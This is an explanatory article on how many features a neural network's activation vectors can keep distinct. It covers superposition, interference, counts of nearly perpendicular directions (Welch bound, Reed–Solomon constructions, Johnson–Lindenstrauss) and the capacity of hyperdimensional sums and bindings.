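# How many items a neural network's internal representations can keep distinct

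## What does it mean for a representation to keep items distinct?

An artificial neural network turns every input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and passes these lists from one layer to the next. In a large language model, each list typically has thousands of entries. The same model can answer questions about far more people, places, words and facts than that, so it cannot set aside one entry for each, and the items have to share entries. A list's capacity is the number of items that can share it before they become hard to tell apart. Capacity affects how much a model can hold in memory, what a search engine that compares such lists can find, and whether an outside observer can determine what a network represents at a given moment.

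Counting the items a representation can keep distinct is difficult partly because "distinct" must first be defined carefully. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) separate seven quantities that have been called capacity. They add that two bounds that appear to conflict often rest on different assumptions about the data, the permitted error or how items are read back.

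### Vectors, features and readouts

For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation vector, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is 2, you can draw the vector on graph paper as an arrow from the origin to the point with those two coordinates. You can't draw it when d is 4,000, but the same algebra applies.

Most of that algebra is the inner product, which multiplies the entries in matching positions of two vectors and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 1), it is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The inner product of a vector with itself is the square of its length, so (3, 4) has length √25 = 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and the same direction. For (3, 4), this is (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of two unit vectors, which we will call their overlap, measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they are the same, 0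 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two directions are near-orthogonal when the absolute value of their overlap is at most some small tolerance ε.

The items that a layer stores are usually features. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as whether a text is in French (1 or 0) or how favourable a film review is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had more difficulty finding a satisfactory definition. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude those that a network represents but people have not yet recognised.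 The paper tentatively defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, that is, a single entry of the vector. The choice of definition affects every count of features in a real network, because m, the number of candidate features, depends on it.

A readout is any procedure that takes the activation vector and returns the value of an item. The simplest kind is a linear readout, which takes the inner product of the activation vector with a fixed vector for that item and adds a constant if needed. Researchers call a readout a probe when they fit it themselves to detect a named feature.

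### The linear representation hypothesis

How a network lays out its features inside the activation vector is an empirical matter. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the features simply add up. Each feature i has its own direction aᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ:

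h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

For a French text about dogs, h would be the "French" direction plus the "dogs" direction plus whatever else the text contains. Absent features have the value 0 and add nothing. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear; the features themselves may be complicated functions of the words. They also give a reason to expect this layout. Most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out in one step a feature that lies along a direction.

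The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. It also describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% on the same boards when the feature was redefined as "mine" or "yours". The survey concludes that the linear representation hypothesis can be true or false only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of data.

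Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs a plane. Anthropic later acknowledged in a *Circuits Updates* note (2024) that the original formulation had combined two claims, that features add and scale like ordinary vectors and that each one occupies a single line. Circular features are compatible with the first claim but not the second. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a clean linear direction, has therefore not held up. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for language models of the current design, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The sum above is best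 treated as a model of many features, and results that assume it apply to a real network only to the extent that the network's features fit it.

### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and this is called superposition. Overlap alone doesn't guarantee that the features can be recovered, so *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) includes recovery in its definition. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single readout procedure must recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance.

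What overlap costs follows from the formula for h. Take a linear readout for feature 1, with readout vector b₁, and form its inner product (written with a dot) with the whole sum:

b₁·h = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + … + zₘ(b₁·aₘ)

The term with z₁ is the signal, and the other terms are interference, the error that other stored items add when one item is read out. Suppose every direction is a unit vector and the readout uses the feature's own direction, so that b₁ = a₁. The signal is then exactly z₁, and each other feature adds its value times its overlap with feature 1. If the overlaps are 0.1 and three other features are present at value 1, the reading is off by at most 0.3. With twenty others present, it can be off by 2, which is twice the size of a signal of 1. The number of features present at once, k, therefore matters as much as the number that might be present. A text touches on only a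 few of the things it could be about, and this sparsity keeps k far below m.

The interference terms can be positive or negative, so some of them cancel, and some can even help. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to store lists of the words occurring in Wikipedia text, and its direction for "December" overlapped with its direction for "Christmas". Because the two words often appear together, the interference moved the reading for "Christmas" in the right direction.

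### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which all of this happens. The activation vector has dimension d = 1, so it is a single number h, and it stores two features, A along +1 and B along −1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present and 0 otherwise. Then h is A's value minus B's.

One readout uses ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU(h) gives a reading for A, and ReLU(−h) gives a reading for B. The alternative is the best possible linear readout, which for A is p + h/2.

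| Present | Probability | h | ReLU reading of A and B | Best linear reading of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | p |
| A only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | p + ½ |
| B only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | p − ½ |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | p |

The ReLU readout errs only when both features are present. They cancel, and it reports neither. To put a score on this, the usual measure is explained variance: 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A feature that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The ReLU readout makes an error of size 1 with probability p², so its explained variance is

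1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

That is 0.89 when p is one in ten and 0.99 when p is one in a hundred. As the features become rarer, one dimension gets arbitrarily close to holding two of them.

The linear readout explains only half the variance however rare the features are, because its average squared error, p(1 − p)/2, is always exactly half the variance. It still does better than the ReLU readout when p is above 1/3, where the ReLU readout explains less than half. Shi and colleagues take the linear readout's limit as a warning that a poor score for a linear probe does not show that the feature is missing from the representation. In the last column of the table, the linear readout's values are wrong, but its reading for "A only" is still half a unit above every other case, so a cut-off placed in that gap would detect A every time except when B is also present.

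Sharing the dimension with the ReLU readout gives an average squared error of p² for each feature, or 2p² in total. Giving the whole dimension to A and always reporting B as absent gives a total error of p, so sharing is more accurate when p is below one half. A fairer alternative would guess B's average instead of 0, and sharing then has the lower error only when p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such opposite pairs during training, without anyone building them in.

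### Neurons that respond to several features

Much of the interest in superposition began with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Researchers keep finding them when they inspect single neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Superposition would account for the finding, because if a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

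A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, does not imply superposition. A neuron can look polysemantic only because the feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a space of two neurons, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's output is then 0.71 times the difference of the two feature values, and the second neuron's is 0.71 times their sum, so both neurons respond to both features. But the rotation does not change the overlap between the directions. Their inner product is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a linear readout along either direction returns its feature with no interference, and the two features are not in superposition.

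One objection to the example is that many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and gives training a reason to line features up with them. The same essay accepts this but argues that features do not always line up. A network that has to multiply two inputs x and y can use the squares of x + y and x − y, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, and its neurons then respond to mixtures of x and y although only two quantities are involved. The essay still attributes a substantial share of observed polysemantic neurons to superposition, and offers no confirmed case of the alternative in a real model. Because neurons can respond to mixtures without superposition, the evidence for superposition has to come from the directions and from what one can recover along them.

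### Four meanings of "distinct"

"Distinct" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different number of dimensions. The table gives rough growth rates for that number, without constants.

| Requirement | What must hold | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directions barely overlap | Every pair among m directions has an overlap of at most ε | Grows like log m for a fixed ε |
| Sums come apart again | A readout recovers the values whenever at most k of m features are present | About k log(m/k) with an unrestricted readout; at most about k² log m with a linear one (Garg and colleagues) |
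| Documents rank correctly | For each query, the relevant documents score above all the rest | Depends on which sets of documents the queries have to bring to the top |
| A later layer can compute with the values | The network produces m new yes-or-no features from the stored ones | At least about √(m log m) for certain families of tasks (Shi and colleagues, after Adler and Shavit) |

The overlap between two directions does not depend on the values stored along them. Small overlap does not guarantee recovery, as the case of twenty features with overlaps of 0.1 showed, and recovery does not always require it. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so they are far from perpendicular and every overlap is −½. If the values are never negative and only one feature is present at a time, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, because the interference in the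 other two outputs is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When all three features are present with equal values, their contributions sum to zero. The representation is then the same as when no feature is present, so no readout can separate the two cases.

A search system can represent every document distinctly and still be unable to produce all the rankings it needs. A common kind of system gives each document and each query a vector, then sorts the documents by inner product. Suppose three documents are represented in one dimension by the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Each number identifies its document, but a positive query ranks document 3 first, a negative query ranks document 1 first, and no query ranks document 2 first. In two dimensions, with the documents spaced around a circle, a query can rank any single document first, but the top two are always neighbours.

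Computation can fail even when recovery scores are high. In the one-dimensional example with p = 0.01, the readout explains 99% of the variance of both features. But suppose the next layer needs to know whether A and B are present together. The value of h is 0 when both are present and also in the far more common case where both are absent, so the layer cannot distinguish the two cases from h alone. A high average score for each feature does not show whether this combination can be detected. The bound in the last row of the table comes instead from the resources a network needs to turn stored values into many new features, so it applies even when those values are intact, whereas merely representing m yes-or-no features takes a number of dimensions that grows like log m.

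## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a given number of dimensions?

A space of d dimensions can hold far more than d directions if small overlaps are acceptable. How many more depends mainly on dε², where ε is the largest permitted overlap, positive or negative, measured as the cosine of the angle between two directions. Setting ε = 0.1 permits angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and ε = 0.01 permits angles within about half a degree of 90. The tolerance adds few directions when dε² is well below 1, but the number of directions grows exponentially with dε² when it is well above 1.

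### Choosing directions at random

The simplest way to get many nearly perpendicular directions is to pick them at random. If we draw two unit vectors in d dimensions independently, with every direction equally likely, we can rotate the space until the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0) without changing their overlap (dot product). The overlap is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for d = 768, 0.016 for d = 4,096 and 0.009 for d = 12,288.

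Overlaps much larger than that are rare, and a little geometry shows how rare. The unit vectors whose first entry is at least ε form a cap on the sphere. Join every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere, and the lines fill a solid cone. The cap's share of the sphere's surface equals the cone's share of the ball's volume. As long as ε is below about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball with its centre at (ε, 0, …, 0) and radius √(1 − ε²). The smaller ball has (1 − ε²)^(d/2) times the volume of the original, which is at most exp(−dε²/2), where exp(x) means e to the power x. An equal cap on the opposite side contains the vectors whose first entry is −ε or lower, so

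chance that the overlap is at least ε in size ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

*Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (2022) derives a bound of the same form from the exact probability distribution of the overlap. Its theorem has the weaker exponent dε²/8, although the variance used in its proof gives dε²/2.

A set of m random vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair overlaps by ε or more is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, which is m(m − 1)·exp(−dε²/2). If m is at most exp(dε²/4), this sum is below 1, so some draws contain no such pair. Therefore, at least exp(dε²/4) directions exist with all pairwise overlaps below ε. With a tenth as many vectors, a single random draw keeps every overlap below ε more than 99% of the time.

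One bit per entry is enough, because vectors whose entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen by a coin flip, satisfy the same bound.

### How much the tolerance matters

The table applies exp(dε²/4) to the widths of four language models, which come from Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*.

| Width d | Model with this width | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
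| 768 | BERT (base) | fewer than 2 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | LLaMA-1 (7B) | 13 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8,192 | LLaMA-2 (70B) | 170 | 8 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

The count is exponential in ε², so halving ε reduces the count to its fourth root. At the width of GPT-3, going from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts twenty trillion directions to about 2,200. That can't be the true maximum, because the space contains 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions, which meet any tolerance. The argument is too weak there because it requires every pair in a single random draw to be within the tolerance.

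### Arrangements that beat a random draw

Choosing the directions one at a time guarantees more of them. Each chosen direction rules out two caps, which together cover at most a fraction 2·exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. Another direction can be added until the caps cover the whole sphere, so the process yields at least ½·exp(dε²/2) directions. This is half the square of the earlier count. For d = 12,288 and ε = 0.05, it raises the guarantee from 2,200 to 2.3 million. Coding theorists call this argument the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

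For small ε, a construction from error-correcting codes goes further. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, point to Reed–Solomon codes, which turn polynomials into vectors. The construction uses arithmetic modulo a prime q, so numbers wrap around to 0 after q − 1. There are q^t polynomials with t coefficients. The vector for a polynomial p has q blocks of q entries each, one block for every value of x. The block for x has 1/√q in the position numbered p(x) and 0 everywhere else. This gives a unit vector with d = q² entries.

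The overlap of two such vectors is the number of values of x at which the two polynomials agree, divided by q. Two different polynomials with t coefficients agree at most t − 1 times, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so no overlap exceeds (t − 1)/q. With q = 61 and t = 4, this gives 61⁴, or about 13.8 million, directions in 3,721 dimensions, with every overlap at most 3/61, just under 0.05.

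| Width and tolerance | One random draw | One direction at a time | Reed–Solomon |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4,096, ε = 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| d = 4,096, ε = 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹² |
| d = 12,288, ε = 0.05 | 2,200 | 2.3 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| d = 12,288, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²² |

The last column uses q = 61 for the narrower space and q = 109 for the wider one, leaving a few hundred dimensions unused. The three figures in each row are lower bounds, so the true maximum is at least the largest of them.

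At small widths, numerical search also beats the random formula. Luisto started from random directions and had a program gradually push them apart, as if they repelled one another. This placed 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no overlap above 0.082, a tolerance at which the random formula, exp(dε²/4), gives fewer than 4. In 2,048 dimensions, the largest overlap among 8,000 directions was 0.053. The search probably fell short of the best arrangement, since the Reed–Solomon construction with q = 23 and t = 3 gives 12,167 directions in 529 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.087.

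### The Welch bound

Comparing areas gives a first upper limit on how many directions any arrangement can fit. If the caps around each direction and its opposite are small enough not to touch, the number of directions is at most the area of the sphere divided by the area of one such pair of caps. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, Luisto gets a ceiling of about 10¹³⁴ this way. But the same calculation gives about 10¹¹⁷ for ε = 0, where the answer is exactly 768, so something other than area limits the number of directions.

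Linear algebra gives a much sharper limit when ε is small. Write the overlaps of m unit vectors in a square table with m rows and m columns, called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, since each vector has overlap 1 with itself. The proof that Shi and colleagues give uses the eigenvalues of this matrix, a set of m numbers with three helpful properties:

- They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is m.
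- At most d of them differ from zero, because the vectors live in d dimensions.
- Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix.

If at most d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, with equality when the d numbers are equal. The squared entries of the matrix therefore total at least m²/d. The diagonal accounts for m of this, and the rest is spread over m(m − 1) overlaps. The average squared overlap is then at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest overlap must be at least as big as the root of the average:

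largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of m directions in d dimensions. With twice as many directions as dimensions, it is about 0.71/√d, and as m grows it approaches 1/√d from below. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so when m is much larger than d, no arrangement has a noticeably smaller average, though a well-chosen one can reduce the largest overlap.

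### What changes at 1/√d

Solving the Welch bound for m gives a ceiling on the number of directions whenever ε is below 1/√d:

m ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

At d = 4,096, the critical value 1/√d is 1/64, or about 0.0156. If ε is half of that, the ceiling is about 5,500 directions, a third more than the number of dimensions. At 90% of the critical value the ceiling is about 21,600, and at 99% it is about 206,000. The ceiling rises steeply as ε approaches 1/√d because the denominator approaches zero. *Uncertainty principles for orthonormal sequences* gives a ceiling of about d² when ε is √(1 − 1/d) times 1/√d, just below the critical value.

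The Welch bound does not limit the number of directions when the allowed overlap is 1/√d or more. The Reed–Solomon construction shows that many more directions do fit, which the lack of a limit alone does not prove. At an overlap of 2/√d, polynomials with three coefficients give d^1.5 directions, or 226,981 in 3,721 dimensions. A network that can tolerate overlaps a few times the typical overlap between random directions can therefore fit far more directions than one that cannot.

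### Alon's rank bound

When the allowed overlap between directions is above 1/√d, the same argument needs an extra step to limit their number. *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (Alon, 2009) uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. The m × m identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has rank m. The Gram matrix of m nearly perpendicular directions is close to the identity, but its rank is at most d. Limiting m therefore requires finding how low the rank of a matrix close to the identity can be.

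The eigenvalue argument answers this well only if the off-diagonal entries are below about 1/√m. Alon makes them smaller by raising every entry of the matrix to some power p. The diagonal stays at 1 and an overlap of ε shrinks to ε^p. The price is a higher rank, since the p-th power of an inner product, multiplied out, is itself an inner product between longer vectors, whose entries are products of p of the original entries. There are (d + p − 1)!/(p!(d − 1)!) such products, so the new rank can't exceed that number. Choosing p to balance the gain against the price gives

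d ≥ c·log m / (ε²·log(1/ε))

for ε between 1/√m and ½, where c is a fixed positive constant that the theorem does not specify. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng later used this bound in their work on linear readouts.

*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) rearranges the bound to cap m, the number of directions, at 2 to the power of a constant times dε²·log(1/ε). The one-at-a-time argument guarantees ½·exp(dε²/2) directions. Apart from constants, the exponents differ only by the factor log(1/ε), so we know that the logarithm of the largest possible m grows roughly like dε². Its value for a given d and ε is much less certain. For d = 12,288 and ε = 0.05, Alon's argument with p = 81 gives a ceiling of roughly 10²¹¹, and the best guarantee in the table above is about 10¹².

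Mathematicians study the general problem as spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere with a required minimum angle between them. Luisto points out that here, unlike in spherical codes, each direction corresponds to two opposite points, because an overlap of −1 is as bad as one of 1. The exact maximum size of a spherical code is mostly unknown in high dimensions. A standard upper limit, due to Kabatiansky and Levenshtein and restated in *Negative curves of small genus on surfaces* (2011), covers angles up to about 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, it allows at most about 1.32^d points when d is large. But an angle of 60 degrees is an overlap of 0.5, which is far too high for reading out many features.

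### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Explanations of superposition often justify the exponential count with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about compressing points that someone has already chosen. Take m points x₁, …, xₘ in a space of any number N of dimensions, and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

d ≥ 4·ln m / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then there is a linear map L from N dimensions to d dimensions such that every pair of points satisfies

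(1 − ε)·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖Lxᵢ − Lxⱼ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖ is length and ln is the natural logarithm. Published versions differ in their constants. This one is by Dasgupta and Gupta, and for small ε it requires about 8·ln m/ε² dimensions. N does not appear in the condition. Luisto gives the example of photographs with a million pixels each, at ε = 0.1: ten thousand of them compress to about 7,000 dimensions, and ten million to about 13,000.

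The proof repeats the random argument with distances in place of overlaps. The map L multiplies a vector by a matrix with d rows and N columns, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For any fixed unit vector u, the squared length of Lu is the average of d squared standard normal numbers. Its expected value is 1, and it differs from 1 by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−d(ε²/4 − ε³/6)). This bound applies to the direction of each difference xᵢ − xⱼ, and if d meets the condition, the m(m − 1)/2 failure probabilities add up to less than 1. At least one matrix therefore preserves every distance to within the allowed error.

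No other method can do much better for every set of points. Larsen and Nelson first proved this for linear maps, then extended it to all maps in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2016). They showed that for almost every ε of interest, some sets of m points need at least a constant times log m/ε² dimensions. This left open the smallest values of ε, near 1/√m. Alon and Klartag proved the lower bound for those values in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* (2016), and Jain proved that a linear map attains it in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026). Up to a constant factor, the dimension needed in the worst case is the smallest of N, m − 1 and log(2 + ε²m)/ε².

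Jain reaches this dimension by repeatedly halving the number of dimensions. At each halving, a random process adjusts the map, and once a distance has drifted by a preset amount, the process stops changing it. The saving over a single random projection is large only when ε is close to 1/√m. For a million points and ε = 0.1, the factor ln m = 13.8 falls to about 9.2. Jain also establishes that, for ε of at least 2/√m, storing all the inner products of m such points in enough dimensions must take about log(2 + ε²m)/ε² bits per point, again up to a constant, which is a constant number of bits for each dimension of the compressed space.

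### Compressing points and packing directions

Compression must preserve the distances among any given set of points. Packing nearly perpendicular directions is easier because any directions with small overlaps will do. Still, results about either problem carry over to the other.

Applying the lemma to m perpendicular unit vectors and the origin gives a packing. The lemma's map nearly preserves the distances between the vectors and also their lengths, which are their distances to the origin. Lengths and distances together determine the overlaps, which are at most 2ε/(1 − ε) after the vectors are rescaled to length 1. This guarantee is much weaker than the direct argument's. An overlap of at most 0.1 requires ε just under 0.05, and in 12,288 dimensions the lemma then guarantees fewer than 50 directions, compared with twenty trillion from the direct argument. In 768 dimensions, with a tolerance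 of about a third, Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees 13.

Conversely, any packing gives a compression of perpendicular unit vectors, which maps each vector to a different direction in the packing. The squared distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 2, and between their images it is 2 minus twice the overlap, so it changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Alon's ceiling on packings therefore gives a minimum dimension for compression, but this minimum is too low by a factor of about log(1/ε).

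The lemma's lower bound can't be used to cap the number of nearly perpendicular directions, because it relies on sets of points that are harder to fit into few dimensions than perpendicular vectors are. For 13.8 million points at ε = 0.05, the lemma requires about 54,000 dimensions, but the Reed–Solomon construction fits that many nearly perpendicular directions into 3,721. The lemma is therefore a poor guide to how many features a layer has room for, because it guarantees too few when used directly.

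### Do billions of concepts fit in 12,288 dimensions?

According to a popular account of language models, billions of concepts fit in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions as nearly perpendicular directions. This is correct as a claim about directions if overlaps of up to 0.1 count as nearly perpendicular. Even when a billion directions are chosen at random, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.08.

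At ε = 0.05, the Reed–Solomon construction fits 1.7 trillion directions, so the random formula's count of only 2,200 does not rule out billions. At ε = 0.02, the largest count from the constructions above is about 1.3 million, from polynomials with three coefficients modulo 109. The upper limits still allow billions at that tolerance, so whether that many fit remains open. Below ε = 0.009, the value of 1/√d, the Welch bound sets the limit, which is about 16,400 directions at half that value.

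A well-known video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown demonstrated the effect with a program that nudged vectors apart, but the method had a flaw. Luisto notes that the program minimised the average overlap, which left some pairs with large overlaps. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 vectors, so thousands with large overlaps can go unnoticed in an average or a histogram. The Welch bound is a quick check on such demonstrations. By this bound, any 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions must include a pair at least 5.7 degrees away from perpendicular.

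The larger problem with the claim is that it treats the number of nearly perpendicular directions as the number of concepts a network can keep distinct. Training may not find a good arrangement of directions even if one exists. A network also rarely represents one concept at a time, so it has to distinguish sums of directions.

### Why small overlaps are not enough

The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section sum to zero, and each pair has an overlap of −½. Directions can also sum to zero when their overlaps are tiny. In d dimensions, the d + 1 directions from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners (a simplex is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three) sum to zero. Every pair has an overlap of −1/d, the smallest size that the Welch bound permits for d + 1 directions. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,097 such directions, and each pair has an overlap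 of −0.00024.

That collision requires thousands of features at once, but the Reed–Solomon construction with q = 61 has one that requires only 61. In every block, the 61 constant polynomials, 0 to 60, occupy each of the 61 positions exactly once, so their vectors add up to a vector with 1/√61 in every entry. The 61 polynomials x, x + 1, ..., x + 60 also occupy each position of every block once, so they have exactly the same sum. The directions within each group are exactly perpendicular, and no overlap between the groups exceeds 1/61. But because the two sums are identical, no readout, linear or otherwise, can determine from the sum which group was present.

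## How many items can be added into one vector and still be told apart?

Someone has to pick the two groups of 61 directions with identical sums deliberately, with the construction in mind. If the directions are random and the items are chosen independently of them, the items can nearly always be recovered from their sum. About 3,000 dimensions are enough to store twenty items out of a million and identify them afterwards with one inner product per candidate.

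This result comes from hyperdimensional computing, the study of how to store and process information in long random vectors. Pentti Kanerva used that name in a 2009 introduction, and Ross Gayler called the field vector symbolic architectures. Researchers in this field can calculate the capacity because they choose the codes instead of training a network to find them.

### Storing a set as a sum

Each of the m candidate items gets its own code, a vector of d entries, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The vector h that stores a set of k items is the sum of their codes. An item counts as in the set if the inner product of its code with h is above 1/2. This inner product is 1 plus interference from the other k − 1 codes if the item is in the set, and only interference from the k stored codes if it is not.

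Random indexing, which grew out of Kanerva's work on memory, also adds up random codes to build word vectors. Each document gets a code, and a word's vector is the sum of the codes for the documents it occurs in. New documents change the vectors without making them longer. A common word's sum contains far too many codes to recover the individual documents, but the method only has to compare words, and words that occur in the same documents get similar sums. These sums are a random projection of the full table of words and documents, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies to them.

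### The typical-case capacity

For an item outside the set, the overlap between its code and any one stored code is typically about 1/√d in size, with variance 1/d. Because the k stored codes are independent, the variances add up to k/d, so the total interference is typically about √(k/d) in size.

The test fails if the interference reaches 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this: a sum of n independent terms, each +c or −c, reaches t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2nc²)). Each of the k overlaps is a sum of d terms of size 1/d, which makes kd terms in all, and t is 1/2, so

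chance of error for one item ≤ exp(−d/(8k))

The same bound covers an item in the set, whose reading has to fall by 1/2 before the test misses it. Adding up the bound over all m candidates gives m·exp(−d/(8k)), and this is at most δ if

d ≥ 8k·ln(m/δ)

*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) derives nearly the same condition for a much wider family of random codes, including codes with normally distributed entries. Its bound has an extra factor of 2 because it counts interference in both directions. This factor adds only about 110 dimensions when k is 20.

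For m = 1,000,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.01, ln(m/δ) is 18.4 and the condition gives about 2,950 dimensions. The interference is then typically 0.08, about a sixth of the size that would cause an error. The table gives the number of dimensions for other values of m and k, with δ = 0.01.

| Items stored, k | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates | 1 billion candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 460 | 740 | 1,010 |
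| 20 | 1,840 | 2,950 | 4,050 |
| 100 | 9,200 | 14,700 | 20,300 |
| 1,000 | 92,000 | 147,000 | 203,000 |

The required width is proportional to the number of stored items, k, but grows only slowly with the number of candidates, m. Multiplying the candidates by a thousand raises it from 2,950 to 4,050 dimensions, while multiplying the stored items by five raises it from 2,950 to 14,700. With a million candidates, a vector of 4,096 dimensions can hold 27 items, and one of 12,288 dimensions can hold 83.

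The formula somewhat overestimates the number of dimensions needed. The interference is close to normally distributed, and using the normal distribution in place of Hoeffding's inequality lowers the estimate from 2,950 to about 2,520. Raising the cut-off above 1/2 also lowers it, because 999,980 items could be wrongly read as present and only 20 could be wrongly read as absent. At a cut-off of 0.6, the estimate is about 2,100 even with Hoeffding's inequality.

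This typical-case guarantee holds for any set chosen independently of the codes, so for an average list of codes, at most 1% of the possible sets of twenty cause an error. Some sets may still fail, and to rule out every failure with this test and random codes, the width must grow with k² instead of k.

### Binding values to roles

A sum does not record order, so the codes for "dog", "bites" and "man" add up to the same vector whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Binding solves this by combining two codes into a new code that resembles neither.

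The simplest way to combine a role with a value is to multiply the matching entries of their codes. For example, with entries of +1 and −1, suppose the role "biter" has the code (1, −1, −1, 1) and the value "dog" has the code (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying this product by the role's code again gives back the code for "dog", (1, 1, −1, −1), because each entry of the role's code times itself is 1.

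This also works on a sum. If h is the sum of k role-value products, multiplying h by the first role's code turns the first product back into its value, the code for "dog", and turns each of the other k − 1 products into a new random-looking vector. These vectors are interference, like the other items in a plain set. The value is read by comparing the result with the codes of all possible values and taking the best match.

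Picking the best match takes fewer dimensions than testing against a cut-off, because the correct value only has to score higher than the wrong ones. The difference between two scores has a variance of about 2k/d, and a wrong value scores higher than the correct one only if noise shifts that difference by more than 1. The chance of this is about exp(−d/(4k)) for each wrong value. Recovering all twenty values with 99% probability, from a million possible values for each role, takes about 1,700 dimensions.

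You can record an item's position in a sequence without a separate code for the position by shifting the entries of the item's code one place for each step back in the sequence, with the last entries wrapping round to the front. Shifting the vector h the other way undoes this. Linear attention, a related method used in some language models, also keeps a sum of bound pairs.

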